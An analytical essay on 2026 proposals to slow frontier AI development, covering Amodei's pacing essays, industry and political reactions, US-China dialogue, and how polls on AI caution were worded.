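In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government for help with tools to slow AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter shows only that they were willing to prepare for a slowdown.

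OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that frontier development might one day accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman said much the same on a podcast. Neither the company nor the employees said when that would happen or who would decide.

Amodei had changed his position in stages. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That month, Anthropic also said that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

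By September Amodei was arguing that developers had to slow down, and his essay set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he ranked a full pause as the hardest to get of the possible agreements with America's adversaries.

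Amodei's ranking is one well-informed person's judgement, and he didn't base it on a study of what China would accept. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies acting alone can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He has put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Bauschard doubts that "lead" is precise enough for this calculation, because one country can have the best model while another has more factories, drones or robots using slightly worse models.

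Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto noted. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Developers' internal models would then keep improving as fast as before, which is what worries Amodei most.

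Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, points out that the endorsements were easy to make because none of them named a rate of progress. He also says that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August to stop a proposed self-regulating body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. If so, Musk lobbied against one form of restraint a few weeks before endorsing another. The two positions can be consistent, but a developer's general support for slowing down is a poor guide to which rules it would accept.

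The promise to admit evaluators is easier to check, because a company either admits them or doesn't. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Zvi thinks this is valuable but says the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If a company hesitates to show its methods to evaluators it invited, it will presumably hesitate more to show them to the Chinese inspectors that whole-lab inspection would depend on.

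### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and let the government block a model's release or training. Amodei wants a law because he considers it "the only way to ensure widespread compliance" (quoted in UA.News).

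In the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The last two reasons are about whether a pause is desirable. The first comes closest to a claim about feasibility, but it is mainly about what would happen if democracies paused and others did not, and it doesn't show that a pause covering everyone is infeasible.

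He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company can make that promise only if it thinks it can stop, so "infeasible" must refer to a pause by the whole world or by the democracies, not one by Anthropic.

Zvi reads the objection roughly this way and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to a pause in principle or only doubts that others would join. It would also help explain how the essay fits with Anthropic's statement about pausing if its rivals did.

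Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan would test how China responds, at the risk of losing part of the US lead in the meantime.

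Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, adds that the two men want developers to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits that day.

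Critics suspected all of them of self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, said the leading firms could keep competitors out through rules that only companies with large legal teams could follow. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Karpf (2026), by contrast, welcomed regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

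These objections affect how to interpret the developers' support, though they are not about feasibility. A company that is ahead may welcome a limit that would keep it ahead but refuse one that would let others catch up, so its support for the first kind is poor evidence that it would comply with the second. Sinha thinks the capture argument is flawed, because a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March.

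### Washington

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He said America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Sacks argued that the two leading companies needed no permission to slow down, and that the risk of lawsuits already gave them reason to be careful. He is right that each could slow down alone, as the pauses show. Antitrust law makes an agreement between them harder. Sinha also points out that liability works only after the harm has happened.

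Yet on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which he considers the key to verifying any later commitment to slow down. In just over two weeks, a president who had refused to slow AI endorsed a measure that could help enforce a slowdown. Whether it does will depend on how much the auditors can see and whether the companies comply, since the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

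Some members of Congress want to go much further, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, whose bill would ban new AI computing capacity. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats, and that House Democrats were about to hold a listening session on AI policy. That is a reporter's impression rather than a count of votes, and people can support a moratorium because of electricity prices or local noise without wanting to slow AI. To become law, the bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his statements suggest that he would not sign it.

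A ban on building data centres would depend less on developers' goodwill than a voluntary pause does, because the construction is hard to hide. It would not stop anyone from training new models on the chips in existing data centres, and it would not bind China.

### Beijing

China's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of trying to exclude China from the governance of AI. The accusation had some basis, since besides a slowdown, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Sinha observes that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

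China's hostile response is therefore evidence against a package in which it slows down and stays behind, but weaker evidence about an agreement on equal terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Bauschard worries that, without a deal, China's leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American programme if they thought an American company was about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

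The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a post on the newsletter Sinocism, Bill suggests making the talks permanent and quarterly. He would limit them to dangers that neither country can deal with alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered diseases, but he doubts that politics will allow even this.

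The United States and China have since done part of this. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The US government called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while China's statement, in *The Express Tribune*, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel. It shows that the two governments can agree to exchange information, which requires very little of either side. Neither has accepted a limit on its own developers, and Nautilus reported in October that both had refused to slow AI through regulation.

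An agreement on testing models before release, which Amodei ranks as easier than a speed limit, would also require companies to change their practices. Only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluations alongside any release over the previous year, according to the Jewish World Review column. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

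### What the polls ask

Polls have found broad support for caution about AI in the United States, but the questions differ in ways that matter.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
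| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center, published in April 2025 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | Whether government regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough | 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that it would not go far enough |

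The Gallup question comes closest to asking about an agreed slower pace. It mentions slower development as a drawback, which makes the result more informative than a question about whether safety is good. But it doesn't specify how much slower, and someone could choose the rules while expecting hardly any delay. The Future of Life Institute's question is closer to asking about a moratorium. Its 64% combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it on one condition, and these groups could disagree about when a moratorium should end. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence when it published the result. Pew's question isn't about pace, so its result can't show support for a pause.

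Changing a question's wording can shift a poll's results by much more than sampling error, which is about two percentage points either way in a random sample of 2,000 people.

AI researchers seem more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. This survey is older than the others and was conducted before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. The question was also about the rate respondents would welcome, and someone can prefer slower progress while opposing every available way to slow it.

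All of these questions are about what people want or fear, and none is about whether a cap or moratorium could be achieved, whether developers would obey it, or whether China would join. Pollsters could ask respondents to suppose that the United States and China had signed a ten-year cap, and then to estimate the chance that both would still be complying after five years. Most people have no special knowledge of this, so it would be a better question for weapons inspectors, chip engineers and treaty negotiators.

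Public opinion about what is desirable can still affect what is politically feasible. A legislator who supported a slowdown would be taking a risk if most voters opposed any slowdown, but polls suggest that voter opposition is not the main obstacle in the United States. The polls don't show how much voters care. Someone may tell Gallup that they prefer safety rules and then vote based on the price of petrol, and a president can ignore 80% of the public on a question that decides few votes. The polls also don't show whether support would last once a pause began to cost people money or delay a medicine they were waiting for.
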